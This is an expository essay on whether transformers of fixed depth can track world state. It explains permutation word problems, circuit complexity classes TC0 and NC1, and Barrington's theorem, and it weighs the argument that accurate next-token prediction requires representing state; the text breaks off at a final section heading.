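# What fixed-depth limits imply for claims that language models track world state

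## States, permutations and the depth of one forward pass

*M²RNN* (2026) defines state tracking as working out the condition of a system from a sequence of updates to it. A reader tracks state when following a chess game move by move, or when remembering who holds the keys in a detective story. Language models, which predict the next piece of a text from the text so far, appear to need the same ability, since what can plausibly come next in a story depends on where its people and objects are. Researchers disagree about how far such models do this internally, and part of the disagreement is mathematical. Most current language models are transformers, networks that pass their input through a fixed number of layers. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires, gives reason to think that a fixed number of layers is too few for some kinds of tracking once the sequence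 of updates is long enough.

### Five balls in five cups

The usual test case is a story about five balls. In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) imagine a document that only lists swaps, and ask where a given ball ends up. Suppose cups 1 to 5 hold balls A to E in order, and each event swaps the contents of two cups. Four swaps then go as follows.

| Event | Cup 1 | Cup 2 | Cup 3 | Cup 4 | Cup 5 |
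|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | A | B | C | D | E |
| swap 1 and 3 | C | B | A | D | E |
| swap 3 and 5 | C | B | E | D | A |
| swap 4 and 2 | C | D | E | B | A |
| swap 1 and 2 | D | C | E | B | A |

Ball A moves to cup 3, then to cup 5, and stays there. Ball C moves to cup 1 immediately and stays there until the last swap moves it to cup 2.

Each row of the table is a state. A state is the set of facts that, together with later events, determines what happens next. For the cups, it is which ball sits in which cup. Someone who knows the current row can forget how the balls got there, because the same later events will have the same result whatever came before. The definition also applies to objects other than balls and cups. In *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, Lee (2026) gives models documents in which five people occupy five rooms, each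 line describes two of them swapping rooms, and a closing question asks for everyone's room. The longest documents contain 1,000 swaps.

### Permutations, groups and the word problem

A permutation is a rearrangement of a fixed number of objects. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, write one as a row of digits, where the first digit gives the new place of the first object, the second digit the new place of the second, and so on. The swap of cups 1 and 3 is 32145. The four swaps of the story combine into the permutation 54213, which moves the ball from cup 1 to cup 5, the ball from cup 2 to cup 4, the ball from cup 3 to cup 2, and so on. The product of two permutations is the result of carrying out one and then the other, and Li and colleagues write it from left to right, in the order of the events. If the starting arrangement is known, the product of the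 events so far gives the current state. Every permutation can be broken down into swaps, so a story made only of swaps can produce any permutation.

The order of events matters. Swapping cups 1 and 3 and then cups 3 and 5 turns ABCDE into CBEDA, with ball A in cup 5. The same swaps in the opposite order turn ABCDE into ABEDC and then into EBADC, with ball A in cup 3. A reader who knows which swaps happened and how often, but not their order, cannot say where the balls are.

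The permutations of five objects form a group, which is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them into another element of the set. Bracketing must not affect the result, so (ab)c equals a(bc). The set must include an identity, an element that changes nothing; for the cups, this is the event in which every ball stays put. Each element must also have an inverse that undoes it. A swap is its own inverse, while the inverse of 54213 is 43521. A structure that meets these conditions except that some elements lack inverses is still a monoid, which suits worlds with irreversible events, such as the loss of a ball.

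Mathematicians call the group of all 120 permutations of five objects S5. One can build a given permutation from swaps in many ways, but the number of swaps is either always even or always odd, and this is the permutation's parity. The product 54213 took four swaps, so it is even. Half of the permutations in S5 are even, and applying one even permutation after another gives an even permutation, so these 60 form a group of their own, A5.

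The word problem for a group or monoid is to compute the product of any given sequence of its elements; algebraists call such a sequence a word. Merrill and colleagues require a solution to handle sequences of every length. Saying where each ball is after any list of swaps is the word problem of S5. Complexity theorists often prefer a yes-or-no version, which asks only whether the product is the identity, meaning that every ball is back where it began. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the theory, uses this version. The yes-or-no version is hardly easier. To test whether a product equals some permutation g, one can add the inverse of g to the end of the sequence and ask whether the longer product is the identity. Running this test in parallel for all 120 permutations identifies the product.

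### Why the story needs five balls

Some word problems reduce to counting. The simplest example in Merrill and colleagues is a world with a single light switch, where each event either flips the switch or leaves it alone. The final position depends only on whether the number of flips is odd or even, so this is the word problem of addition modulo 2. Addition modulo 60 works the same way. A minute hand that starts at the top of the hour and moves forward by 7, 20 and 45 minutes ends at 12 minutes past, whatever the order of the moves. Groups in which order never matters are called commutative.

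A solvable group is one that can be built up in steps from commutative groups. The order of operations may matter in such a group, but a fixed number of rounds of counting is still enough to find the result of a sequence. For example, suppose a triangular card lies on a table, and each event either turns it clockwise by a third of a circle or flips it over about a fixed line. A turn followed by a flip leaves the corners in different places from a flip followed by a turn, so the two kinds of event do not commute. Two rounds of counting still give the card's final position. The first counts the flips to find whether the card is face up or face down at each moment. The second adds up the turns modulo 3, counting each as plus one if the card was face up at the time and minus one if it was face down. The card's six possible positions correspond to the six permutations of its corners, so this procedure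 solves the word problem of S3, the group of permutations of three objects.

With five objects, the procedure stops after its first round. Parity is again a count, and it separates the even permutations from the odd ones. The even permutations form A5, which is not commutative and has no commutative layer left to remove, so neither S5 nor A5 is solvable. A5 has 60 elements and is the smallest group that is not solvable. The group of 24 permutations of four balls, for example, is solvable. Merrill and colleagues compare A5 with addition modulo 60 and with a third group of 60 elements that is solvable but not commutative. Because all three groups are the same size, any difference in difficulty has to come from their structure.

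### What happens in one forward pass

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token and usually its place in the text. The vectors then go through a series of layers, each of which applies attention and then a small feed-forward network. Strobl and colleagues describe both steps in full. In attention, the layer takes each position, scores it and every earlier one, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and mixes information from those positions in proportion to the weights. Later positions get no weight, because the model has to predict text it has not yet received. The feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, an output step converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. A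 forward pass is one run from the input tokens through all the layers to a prediction.

Each layer processes all positions at the same time, using inputs from the layer below. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Ceiling of a Task* that information can therefore take at most as many steps in a forward pass as there are layers. If each swap in the story is one token, the vector at the fourth swap can draw on all four swaps in the first layer. It cannot draw on an arrangement that the first layer computes at the third swap, because that result becomes available only to the second layer. A network that updated the arrangement one swap at a time would therefore need a layer for every swap. Li and colleagues describe this procedure, in which the state after each event appears one layer higher than the state before it, as one of several that a transformer might follow. A network of 100 layers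 that worked this way could not track the arrangement through a story of 200 swaps. There are faster methods, because free bracketing allows a network to combine swaps in the middle of the story before it has computed the result of the beginning, but these also need more layers as the story grows.

Doubling the length of a text doubles the number of vectors in every layer of a transformer and more than doubles the number of comparisons that attention makes. All the extra work happens in parallel, however, so a longer input adds what He and colleagues call width, but not depth. The number of layers is set by the model's design and is the same for a text of ten tokens as for one of a hundred thousand.

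A recurrent network does more sequential work on longer inputs. It keeps a vector that represents the text so far and updates it with each new token, so a text of 1,000 tokens leads to 1,000 updates, each starting from the result of the one before. This process suits composing swaps, and Merrill and colleagues found that a simple recurrent network learned to compose permutations with a single layer.

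A transformer can also lengthen its computation by generating text. It appends each token it produces to the input and runs another forward pass on the longer sequence, so each pass can use the tokens that earlier passes produced. A written chain of thought can therefore carry a state that no single pass could compute. Without such tokens, the layers are the only sequential steps.

### Circuits, TC0 and NC1

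Complexity theorists turn these remarks about depth into theorems by replacing the network with a Boolean circuit. A circuit is a diagram of gates, each of which takes bits (zeros and ones) and outputs a bit. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and a majority gate if at least half are. A NOT gate reverses its one input. A circuit's size is how many gates it has, and its depth is the largest number of gates that a signal passes through on its way to the output. Since a circuit has a fixed number of inputs, a problem such as the swap story needs a family of circuits, one for each input length. Theorists then study how size and depth have to grow with that length. They need to limit size because a shallow circuit of enormous size can store the answer to every possible input.

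TC0 is the class of problems that such families solve with constant depth and polynomial size, using AND, OR, NOT and majority gates with any number of inputs. Polynomial size means that the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. These circuits can solve problems such as sorting and multiplying whole numbers because majority gates can count. In the light switch example, a first level of gates tests, for every number k at once, whether at least k of the events were flips (a majority gate can do this if its inputs are padded with constant bits). A second level compares neighbouring tests to find the exact count, and a last gate outputs 1 if that count is odd. The depth stays the same however many events there are. For any solvable group, a fixed number of such rounds of counting is enough to solve the word problem, so that problem is also in TC0.

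NC1 is the class of problems solvable by circuits whose gates take at most two inputs and whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length, so doubling the input adds only a constant amount of depth. The swap story belongs to this class. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026) proves this for objects that change places in a video, and the same argument applies here. A circuit can multiply the first swap by the second, the third by the fourth, and so on, all at once, then multiply neighbouring products in the same way until one is left. Sixteen swaps take four rounds and 1,000 swaps take ten. Each multiplication needs only a small, fixed amount of circuitry, because a table of 120 by 120 entries holds every product in S5.

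Everything in TC0 is also in NC1, and most complexity theorists believe that NC1 is larger. Barrington proved in 1989 that the word problem of S5, which is the problem in the swap story, is complete for NC1. This means that simple constant-depth circuits can translate every problem in NC1 into it, so if TC0 contained the S5 problem, it would contain all of NC1. Under mild assumptions about numerical precision, a forward pass through a fixed number of layers can compute only what is in TC0. If the two classes differ, then no transformer of fixed depth can follow the five balls through stories of every length in one pass.

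The claim that they differ is still a conjecture. Merrill and colleagues note that nobody has proved any polynomial-time problem to be outside TC0, and *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) still counts proofs of that general kind among the field's central open problems. In November 2026, Lee stated the limit on transformers as conditional on the same conjecture.

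## The case that accurate prediction requires tracking state

The limit on fixed-depth networks matters little unless a language model needs to follow the situation a text describes. Many researchers believe that training on next-token prediction creates this need. In their view, a model that keeps getting better at prediction must be working out the state of the world behind the text.

### Who makes the argument

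In *ilya sutskever*, a March 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, said that a model can predict the next token accurately only if it understands "the underlying reality" that produced it. He argued that the statistical patterns in text come from things in the world, such as the thoughts and feelings of the people who wrote it, and that a model has to capture those things to compress the patterns well.

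Sutskever made the same case that month to Jensen Huang, the chief executive of NVIDIA. According to NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023), he said that a network that learns to predict text learns "some representation of the process that produced the text". His example, which appears in Thompson's transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), is a detective novel. On the last page the detective gathers everyone and announces the culprit's name, which the model has to predict. A model that has learned only how detective novels sound could name any of the characters. To give the right one a high probability, it has to use the clues. In Sutskever's view, understanding is a matter of degree and increases as predictions improve.

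His remarks cover both general facts and facts specific to one text. He also tells Huang that models trained on text but not images can state that red is closer to orange than to blue. Such general facts hold across texts, so a model can store them in its parameters during training. The culprit's name is specific to one book, so the model has to infer it from the preceding pages, as it does when tracking state.

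Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, draw the same distinction. They call Sutskever's intuition natural but "not formal", and try to make the argument more rigorous using computational mechanics, a theory of prediction that grew out of the study of chaotic systems. In their setting, the text comes from a hidden Markov model, a machine that moves at random between hidden states and emits a token at each move. Even someone who knows exactly how the machine works must infer its current state from the tokens so far. The best possible answer is a belief state, which assigns a probability to each hidden state and changes with every new token. In the swap story, the text reports every event, so the belief state assigns probability 1 to one arrangement of the balls and amounts to the state itself.

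Researchers who look inside trained networks start from what the models can do. Li and colleagues observe that language models perform tasks, from telling stories to writing code, that "appear to require tracking the unobserved state of an evolving world". They include board games among these tasks. In Othello, whether a move is legal depends on the colours of the discs on the board, and a reader given only the past moves has to work out which discs have changed colour. Experiments that found traces of board positions and story facts in the activations of such models support this version of the case. Li and colleagues still consider how the models arrive at the state an open question, and they mention that state tracking may be an illusion.

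### The premises

Stripped of its settings, the argument runs as follows.

1. Two histories that lead to different states have different continuations: some later text is more probable after one than after the other.
2. An accurate predictor gives each continuation close to its true probability, so it gives these continuations different probabilities after the two histories.
3. A network can produce different outputs for two inputs only if its computation differs between them.

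The computation of an accurate predictor must therefore distinguish between histories that lead to different states.

Premise 3 is probably uncontroversial for a deterministic network. Premise 2 holds only if the predictor's errors are smaller than the difference between the true probabilities, so a rough predictor may fail to distinguish states with nearly the same continuation probabilities.

Premise 1 depends on what counts as a state. If the description of the five cups included the colour of the tablecloth, and no later sentence mentioned it, two histories could differ in state and still have identical continuations. Computational mechanics makes the premise true by definition, because it places two histories in the same state exactly when they give the same probabilities for the entire future. But states defined this way describe the text and may leave out much of the world. For example,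 if a document lists swaps forever and never mentions where a ball is, and its author picks the swaps without regard to the arrangement, a perfect predictor of that document can ignore the balls.

It also matters that the premise concerns the whole continuation, because two states can give the same probabilities for the next token but different ones for a later token. Shai and colleagues describe a process that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit. Suppose a reader knows this pattern but starts at an unknown point in it. If the first two tokens are 01, the next must be the random bit, and the one after it must be 0. If the first two tokens are 10, the reader cannot tell whether the random bit was the 1 or the 0. The next token is again equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the one after it has only a one in four chance of being 0. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) defines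 a summary of the past that suffices for the next token separately from one that suffices for the whole future.

Two histories may differ only in what they make likely several tokens later. An accurate model that predicts one token at a time must still reflect that difference eventually, because the probability of a continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. If two histories give a continuation different probabilities, the next-token probabilities must differ for at least one of its tokens, and so must an accurate model's outputs at that point. The outputs may agree at every earlier token.

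### What it costs not to know where one ball is

Suppose a swap story ends with "Ball A is now in cup" followed by a number, and the five possible numbers are equally common across many such stories. Training scores the model's prediction by its log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, measured here in bits, using base-2 logarithms. Without information about the arrangement, a model can do no better than give each cup a probability of 1/5, for a loss of log2 5 ≈ 2.32 bits. A model that has computed the arrangement gives the right cup a probability of 1, for a loss of zero.

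Partial knowledge of where the ball is removes part of the loss. A model that has narrowed the possibilities to two cups loses 1 bit. One that picks the right cup nine times in ten, gives its choice a probability of 0.9 and spreads the rest evenly, loses 0.67 bits on average. These figures quantify Sutskever's remark about degrees. If the average loss at this token is 0.67 bits, the model's outputs must carry at least 2.32 − 0.67 = 1.65 bits of information about where the ball is, regardless of how the network computes them.

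When a text goes on to reveal where every ball is, knowing the whole arrangement helps a model predict it. A model with no information about the arrangement has a loss of 2.32 bits on the first ball, 2 bits on the second because four cups remain, and so on down to zero on the fifth, for a total of log2 120 = 6.91 bits.

Training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the average loss, so it favours any change that brings the outputs closer to the true arrangement. This pressure can be weak. If one token in a thousand reveals a ball's position, perfect tracking lowers the average loss by 0.0023 bits per token, and other improvements may be easier to learn. The loss also depends only on the probabilities the model outputs, not on how the network computes them.

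### Outputs, activations and stored states

People draw three conclusions from this argument, often without separating them: that a model's outputs depend on the state, that an observer could read the state from the model's activations (the numbers in its internal vectors), and that the model stores a state and updates it event by event.

If a model is accurate at the tokens where the state makes a difference, its outputs must depend on the state. High overall accuracy is weaker evidence, because something simpler than the state may predict most tokens nearly as well. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six openly available language models sequences of 20,000 tokens from hidden Markov models and compared their accuracy with that of simple predictors that look only at the last few tokens. A predictor that used about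 three to five tokens typically matched Qwen3.5-9B, though the most demanding case required eleven. Balcells and colleagues point out that a rule of thumb about recent tokens could match this accuracy without computing any belief state. They looked for belief states inside the models because the predictions alone could not show whether the models computed them.

Such rules help much less in the swap story. Enough random swaps make ball A equally likely to be in any cup. A predictor that sees only the last ten swaps of a long story doesn't know where the ball was before them, so its loss on the ball's position stays at 2.32 bits. A model that does well at the end of long swap stories must be using the early swaps too, which is why the example suits the argument better than ordinary prose.

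The premises do not guarantee that a simple decoder can find the state already worked out in the activations. A sufficiently powerful decoder could always recover the state, because the vectors across all positions encode the whole text, so it could extract the list of swaps and do the tracking itself. *The Belief State Transformer* (Hu, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) proves that accurate next-token prediction does not guarantee that a simple decoder will succeed. Its example is a language with only two sentences, ACA and BCB, which are equally common. The second letter is always C, so a perfect predictor can encode the first letter as the same vector whether it is A or B. That vector is useless for predicting the third letter, but the predictor still gets it right because the first letter remains in its input and it can look at it again.

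A transformer could do the same with a swap story. While the story is still listing swaps, the next token need not depend on where the balls are, so the vector at that point need not contain their arrangement. The transformer could wait until the words "Ball A is now in cup" and then trace that one ball through the list, without ever representing where the other four are.

A recurrent network can use the past only through the vector it carries forward, so it cannot recover a distinction that the vector has dropped. Shai and colleagues cite a theorem that if a recurrent network always predicts the next token as well as possible, its vector must contain all the information from the past that bears on the entire future. They call the implication for transformers "much less obvious" and hypothesize that the information should be present across the layers at each position. An earlier forum post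 on the same work made the stronger claim that optimal prediction requires an observer to implement the full process of belief updating. The ACA example shows why the more cautious wording is right, at least if one looks for the belief in the vector from which the network makes its prediction.

Even when the information is present, the premises don't determine its format. Shai and colleagues report that someone constructed a transformer by hand that predicts one of their test processes perfectly but does not represent the belief states linearly, so a linear decoder would miss them. Experiments have found, surprisingly, that trained transformers often do represent belief states linearly.

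Training the network to make additional predictions can close part of the gap. Hu and colleagues train a network to encode the beginning and end of a text separately, then use both encodings to predict the token after the beginning and the token before the end. They prove that if the network predicts both perfectly, its encoding of the beginning is a belief state. One could generate the rest of the text backwards from that encoding alone, starting with the last token, so the encoding must contain everything the beginning implies about the rest. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) describes a network that also learns to predict its own next internal vector. Both methods would be unnecessary if next-token accuracy already guaranteed a belief state.

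The claim that the model stores a state and updates it event by event goes furthest beyond the premises, which specify the histories a computation must distinguish but not the order of its steps. The transformers that Li and colleagues trained on permutations appeared to combine neighbouring events into blocks and the blocks into larger blocks, and the experiments found no evidence of step-by-step simulation. In the procedure that fits best, after two layers the vector at the eighth swap holds the combined effect of swaps five to eight. That effect is a rule for rearranging any five balls, and it becomes a state only when the blocks reach back to the start of the story. Shai and colleagues found the beliefs in their networks but say they did not test whether the networks carry out belief updates. A recurrent network is again the exception, since it revises its vector at every token by design.

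### Whether the model can compute the state

The argument also assumes, usually without stating it, that the model can compute the state. A list of swaps determines where ball A is, so the text contains enough information to predict the last token with zero loss. But the network still has to compute the answer from the swaps. A network that cannot do this will keep making errors however strongly training penalises them, and the argument does not apply to it because it is not an accurate predictor.

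Sutskever nearly makes this point in his interview with Patel. When Patel suggests that models are bad at multistep reasoning, Sutskever replies that they are bad at it when they aren't allowed to "think out loud" and quite good when they are. A reader of a detective novel can pause before the last page to think, but a model that has to name the culprit immediately has one forward pass in which to work it out.

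Sometimes the obstacle is training. Hu and colleagues trained small transformers on star graphs, in which several paths lead outwards from a central node. The task is to write out the path from the centre to a given goal. Each step after the first is easy, because only one edge leads onwards, but the first step requires finding out which path contains the goal. Transformers trained with the ordinary next-token objective learned the easy steps and chose the path at random, so with five paths they succeeded at most one time in five. Choosing at random among five paths adds 2.32 bits to the loss, the same as not knowing the position of ball A, yet the models did not learn to choose correctly. Earlier results show that transformers can represent a solution, so Hu and colleagues attribute the failure to optimisation. They prove that once a network has perfected the easy steps, learning the first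 step is at least as hard as learning the parity of a long string of bits, a task on which gradient-based training is known to struggle.

In other cases, the network may be unable to implement a solution. Computational mechanics describes what an optimal predictor must know but doesn't limit the computation needed to work it out. Shai and colleagues write the belief state after a sequence of tokens as a row of initial probabilities multiplied by one matrix per token, then rescaled to sum to one. For the five balls, the row has 120 entries, one for each arrangement, and each swap reorders them. Since the last sentence may be about any of the balls, an optimal predictor must be able to compute the whole product, which is the word problem of S5. If NC1 is larger than TC0, a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot solve this problem in one pass for stories of every length.

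## Why a fixed-depth transformer cannot compose permutations at every length

The proof converts any transformer with a fixed number of layers into a family of constant-depth circuits and uses Barrington's theorem to reduce any problem in NC1 to composing a sequence of permutations of five objects.

### From a transformer to a circuit

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved the part of the argument about transformers. They assume log precision, meaning that for an input of n tokens, each value in the network has a bit length proportional to log n. A vector holds a fixed number of these values, so it takes at most c log2 n bits, where c does not change with n. A vector can therefore store its own position in the text, or pointers to a few other positions, but not the whole text.

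A vector of c log2 n bits can take n^c values, which is polynomial in n, so a circuit can compute any function of the vector from a lookup table of polynomial size. For example, if n is 1,024 and c is 2, the vector has 20 bits and can take 2^20 = 1,048,576 values, which is 1,024 squared. NOT gates negate the input bits. For each possible value, an AND gate checks whether the input equals that value. For each output bit, an OR gate combines the outputs of the AND gates for the values at which that bit should be 1. The circuit has depth three for any function.

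The circuit needs majority gates for the sums inside attention because a lookup table would be too large. Each sum runs over up to n positions, so its input has about n log n bits, and a table of all possible inputs would be larger than any polynomial in n. Merrill and Sabharwal write each number as a whole number times a power of two. The circuit rescales these numbers until all are whole, adds them exactly, and rounds the total back to the original number of bits. Since the exponents have only about log n bits, the rescaled numbers have at most polynomially many digits. Adding n numbers of that size is a classical TC0 problem. Majority gates can count the ones in every binary column at once, as they counted the flips of the light switch, and combining the column counts adds only constant depth.

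If s is the depth of this addition circuit, the cost of one layer is as follows.

| Step | What the circuit needs as input | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Score one position against another | two vectors | 3 |
| Add up the scores for a position | up to n scores | s |
| Weight a vector by its share of the total | a score, the total and a vector | 3 |
| Add up the weighted vectors | up to n vectors | s |
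| Combine the attention heads and apply the feed-forward network | one result per head and the old vector | 3 |

Each layer runs several copies of the attention step, called attention heads. The circuit handles all heads and positions in parallel, so a longer text makes it wider but no deeper. Each layer adds 9 + 2s to the circuit's depth, and converting tokens into vectors at the start adds 3. A transformer of 100 layers therefore becomes a circuit of depth 903 + 200s for a text of any length. Letting each position attend only to earlier ones adds no depth, because it just removes terms from the sums.

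The proof uses only the size of the input to each step, so changing the scoring rule, activation function, normalisation or weights leaves the depth unchanged. Training therefore cannot take the network out of TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal suspect that this limit comes from parallelism, and that any architecture as easy to parallelise as the transformer will have similar limits.

A circuit family can use an unrelated circuit for each input length n, and some such families solve problems that no algorithm can. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore also show that a single procedure, using memory proportional to log n, can print the right circuit for every n. Such a family is called uniform. The limit on transformers then only has to assume that no uniform family of constant-depth circuits can solve the swap problem, even if a non-uniform family could.

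### Barrington's theorem

The depth of an NC1 circuit grows with log n. Copying the gates that feed several others turns the circuit into a formula, in which each gate feeds only one other, without increasing the depth. Barrington showed how to translate any formula into a sequence of permutations of five objects.

He encodes truth values as permutations of five balls. The identity stands for false, and a 5-cycle, which sends all five balls round a single loop, stands for true. A program is a list of instructions, each of which reads one input bit and contributes one permutation if the bit is 1 and another if it is 0. The program computes a formula if the product of these permutations is a chosen 5-cycle whenever the formula is true and the identity whenever it is false. A formula that is just one input bit needs only one instruction, which contributes the 5-cycle if the bit is 1 and the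 identity if it is 0.

To compute AND, Barrington uses a commutator, which is the product of a, b, the inverse of a and the inverse of b. In this example, a is 23451, which moves each ball to the next cup and the ball in cup 5 to cup 1. The permutation b is 31524, which moves the balls from cup 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 4, 4 to 2, and 2 to 1. As before, the permutations act from left to right.

| Event | Cup 1 | Cup 2 | Cup 3 | Cup 4 | Cup 5 |
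|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | A | B | C | D | E |
| a = 23451 | E | A | B | C | D |
| b = 31524 | A | C | E | D | B |
| inverse of a = 51234 | C | E | D | B | A |
| inverse of b = 24153 | D | C | A | E | B |

Ball A has gone from cup 1 to cup 3, C from cup 3 to cup 2, B from cup 2 to cup 5, E from cup 5 to cup 4, and D from cup 4 to cup 1. The product is 35214, which is again a 5-cycle.

Suppose a and its inverse are applied only when an input bit x is 1, and b and its inverse only when an input bit y is 1. If both bits are 1, the four permutations compose to the 5-cycle 35214. If x is 0, only b and its inverse can remain, and they cancel. If y is 0, a and its inverse cancel in the same way. The product is therefore a 5-cycle exactly when x AND y is true, so four instructions are enough to compute AND.

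The same recipe works when x and y are themselves formulas with programs of their own. It then needs two programs for x, one producing a and one producing the inverse of a, and two for y. Renumbering the cups can turn any 5-cycle into any other and leaves the identity unchanged, so it can convert a program for one 5-cycle into an equally long program for another. NOT adds no instructions, because multiplying the last instruction's two permutations by the inverse of the program's 5-cycle makes the program produce the identity for "true" and a 5-cycle for "false". OR follows from AND and NOT, since x OR y is false only when both x and y are false.

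Each level of AND or OR gates therefore makes the program at most four times as long, so a formula with d such levels has a program of at most 4^d instructions. If d is k log2 n, then 4^d equals n^(2k), so the length is polynomial in n. For example, a balanced formula for the AND of 1,024 bits has ten levels and yields 4^10 = 1,048,576 instructions. This is far more than an AND needs, but the method works for every formula.

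The result is easy to write as a swap story. Every permutation in the program is even, so A5 would work as well as S5. Every even permutation is the product of exactly four swaps, since doing the same swap twice changes nothing and can pad a shorter product. An AND of two bits becomes a story of 16 swaps. At the end, ball A is back in cup 1 if the formula is false and in some other cup if it is true, since a 5-cycle moves every ball. Finding where one ball ends up is therefore as hard as the general problem.

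The trick fails in a solvable group. In a commutative group, every commutator is the identity, so the program always outputs "false". Other solvable groups allow a few levels of nesting. With four balls, every commutator is one of the 12 even permutations. Commutators of those belong to a set of four, the identity and the three permutations that swap the balls in two pairs. These four commute with each other, so a third level of commutators produces only the identity. In every solvable group, nested commutators all become the identity after a fixed number of levels, while a formula for an NC1 problem may need more levels as n grows. In A5, the commutator of two 5-cycles can be another 5-cycle, as in the table, so the nesting can continue to any depth.

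This explains why Barrington's construction fails for solvable groups, but it does not show that their word problems are easy. They are easy because they can be solved by rounds of counting, as in the example of the triangular card.

### Putting the halves together

Suppose a transformer with a fixed number of layers solved the S5 word problem at every length. The simulation would turn it into constant-depth circuits of polynomial size. Barrington's programs translate an input to any other problem in NC1 into a sequence of polynomially many permutations. Each permutation depends on a single input bit, so the translation takes almost no circuitry. Every problem in NC1 would then be in TC0. If the two classes differ, no such transformer exists.

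For every fixed-depth transformer, there is a length at which it gets at least one sequence wrong, and that length may depend on the transformer. There is no single length at which all of them must fail, because a network with more layers can go through more rounds of combining blocks of swaps. A model developer who knows the maximum length in advance can, at least in principle, choose enough layers.

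A stronger assumption is that constant-depth circuit families cannot solve the problem even if they are non-uniform, meaning that the circuits for different lengths need not be related. Under this assumption, for any fixed number of layers, number of attention heads and constant c, there is a length at which every transformer within those limits fails, including one built for that length alone. Otherwise, one could pick a successful transformer for each length and convert each into a circuit, producing a family that the assumption rules out. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) uses non-uniform circuit classes for its own hardness result.

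In either version, the failures occur at infinitely many lengths, because a circuit could store the answers for any finite number of failing lengths. The result does not establish where the first failure occurs or how common errors are at the lengths where the network fails. Five cups allow ten possible swaps, so there are 10^1000 stories of 1,000 swaps, and one wrong answer among them would be enough to make the network fail at that length. The proof does not address average-case hardness, which concerns how often a network must go wrong.

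### What the result assumes

The argument depends most on the conjecture that TC0 differs from NC1. No proof or refutation appears to have gained acceptance by late November 2026. Researchers probably believe the conjecture largely because no one has found constant-depth circuits for problems such as S5. The methods that established limits on weaker constant-depth circuits in the 1980s fail for circuits with majority gates, and Razborov and Rudich later identified a general obstacle to proofs of that type.

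Complexity theory has been changing quickly, however. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* reports that in autumn 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how slowly any algorithm must solve certain search problems. The hypothesis's two originators and Ryan Williams, a prominent sceptic of it, were helping to organise an independent review. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* reports that on 23 November both companies published proofs of Valiant's conjecture, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. Neither announcement settles whether TC0 equals NC1. But if the disproof of the exponential time hypothesis survives review, a hardness assumption that hundreds of studies relied on will have been false, which seems a reason to be slightly less confident that TC0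 and NC1 differ.

Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that transformers could supply evidence about the conjecture. If a transformer trained on a problem such as S5 generalised perfectly to harder instances than it had seen, this would hint that the problem is in TC0. Failure would be much less informative, because training can miss solutions that exist, as it did with the star graphs of Hu and colleagues.

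The precision assumption also matters. Earlier theoretical work showed that transformers with unlimited precision can carry out any computation, because a single number can encode unlimited information. Real networks store each value in a fixed number of bits, often 16 or 32. For a text of a million tokens, log2 n is about 20, so log precision is a reasonable assumption at current lengths and becomes a generous one as texts get longer.

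The constant c can be very large. A vector of 8,192 numbers with 16 bits each has 131,072 bits, and a lookup table for it would need 2^131,072 rows, a number with more than 39,000 digits. A real feed-forward network consists of additions and multiplications, which much smaller circuits can compute, so the table's size is not an estimate of what a transformer can do. But it does show that the simulation describes how circuit size grows with input length and puts no useful limit on a particular network reading a particular text. Merrill and Sabharwal say that their results do not rule out practical transformers solving hard problems when n is relatively small.

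The assumption of fixed depth excludes networks whose number of layers grows with the input length n, even as slowly as log n. It also excludes models that read their own earlier output, which Merrill and Sabharwal note would violate their set-up. The circuits must also have polynomial size, because larger ones could store the answers.

### When the precision is constant

If numerical precision stays fixed as the text gets longer, the limits are tighter, and for S5 they no longer depend on a conjecture. This is partly because such a network cannot average over a long text. Merrill and colleagues point out that uniform attention over n tokens requires a weight of 1/n, which eventually becomes too small for the network's number format.

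*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) collects the theoretical results on this case. Under one standard model of fixed-precision arithmetic, a transformer with ordinary softmax attention can track exactly the finite worlds built from write-once facts, such as a vase that breaks and stays broken. With the different rounding of left-to-right floating-point addition, it can also track some worlds in which a new value overwrites an old one. But none of these variants can track worlds beyond those algebraists call aperiodic, where repeating the same event eventually stops making a difference.

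A light switch is not aperiodic, because each further flip changes its position again, so a fixed-precision transformer cannot track it at every length. Every light switch story can be written as a swap story whose only events are "swap cups 1 and 2" and "do nothing". Ball A is in cup 1 after an even number of swaps and in cup 2 after an odd number. A fixed-precision transformer that solved the S5 word problem at every length could therefore also track the light switch, so no such transformer can exist, whether or not TC0 equals NC1.

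Constant precision describes the hardware literally and gives a stronger conclusion, but that conclusion depends more on rounding than on depth. A constant-precision network cannot keep track of whether a light switch is on or off, and that failure has little to do with the structure of S5. Log precision removes that obstacle, and the distinction between solvable and non-solvable groups then appears.

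### What a log-precision transformer can track

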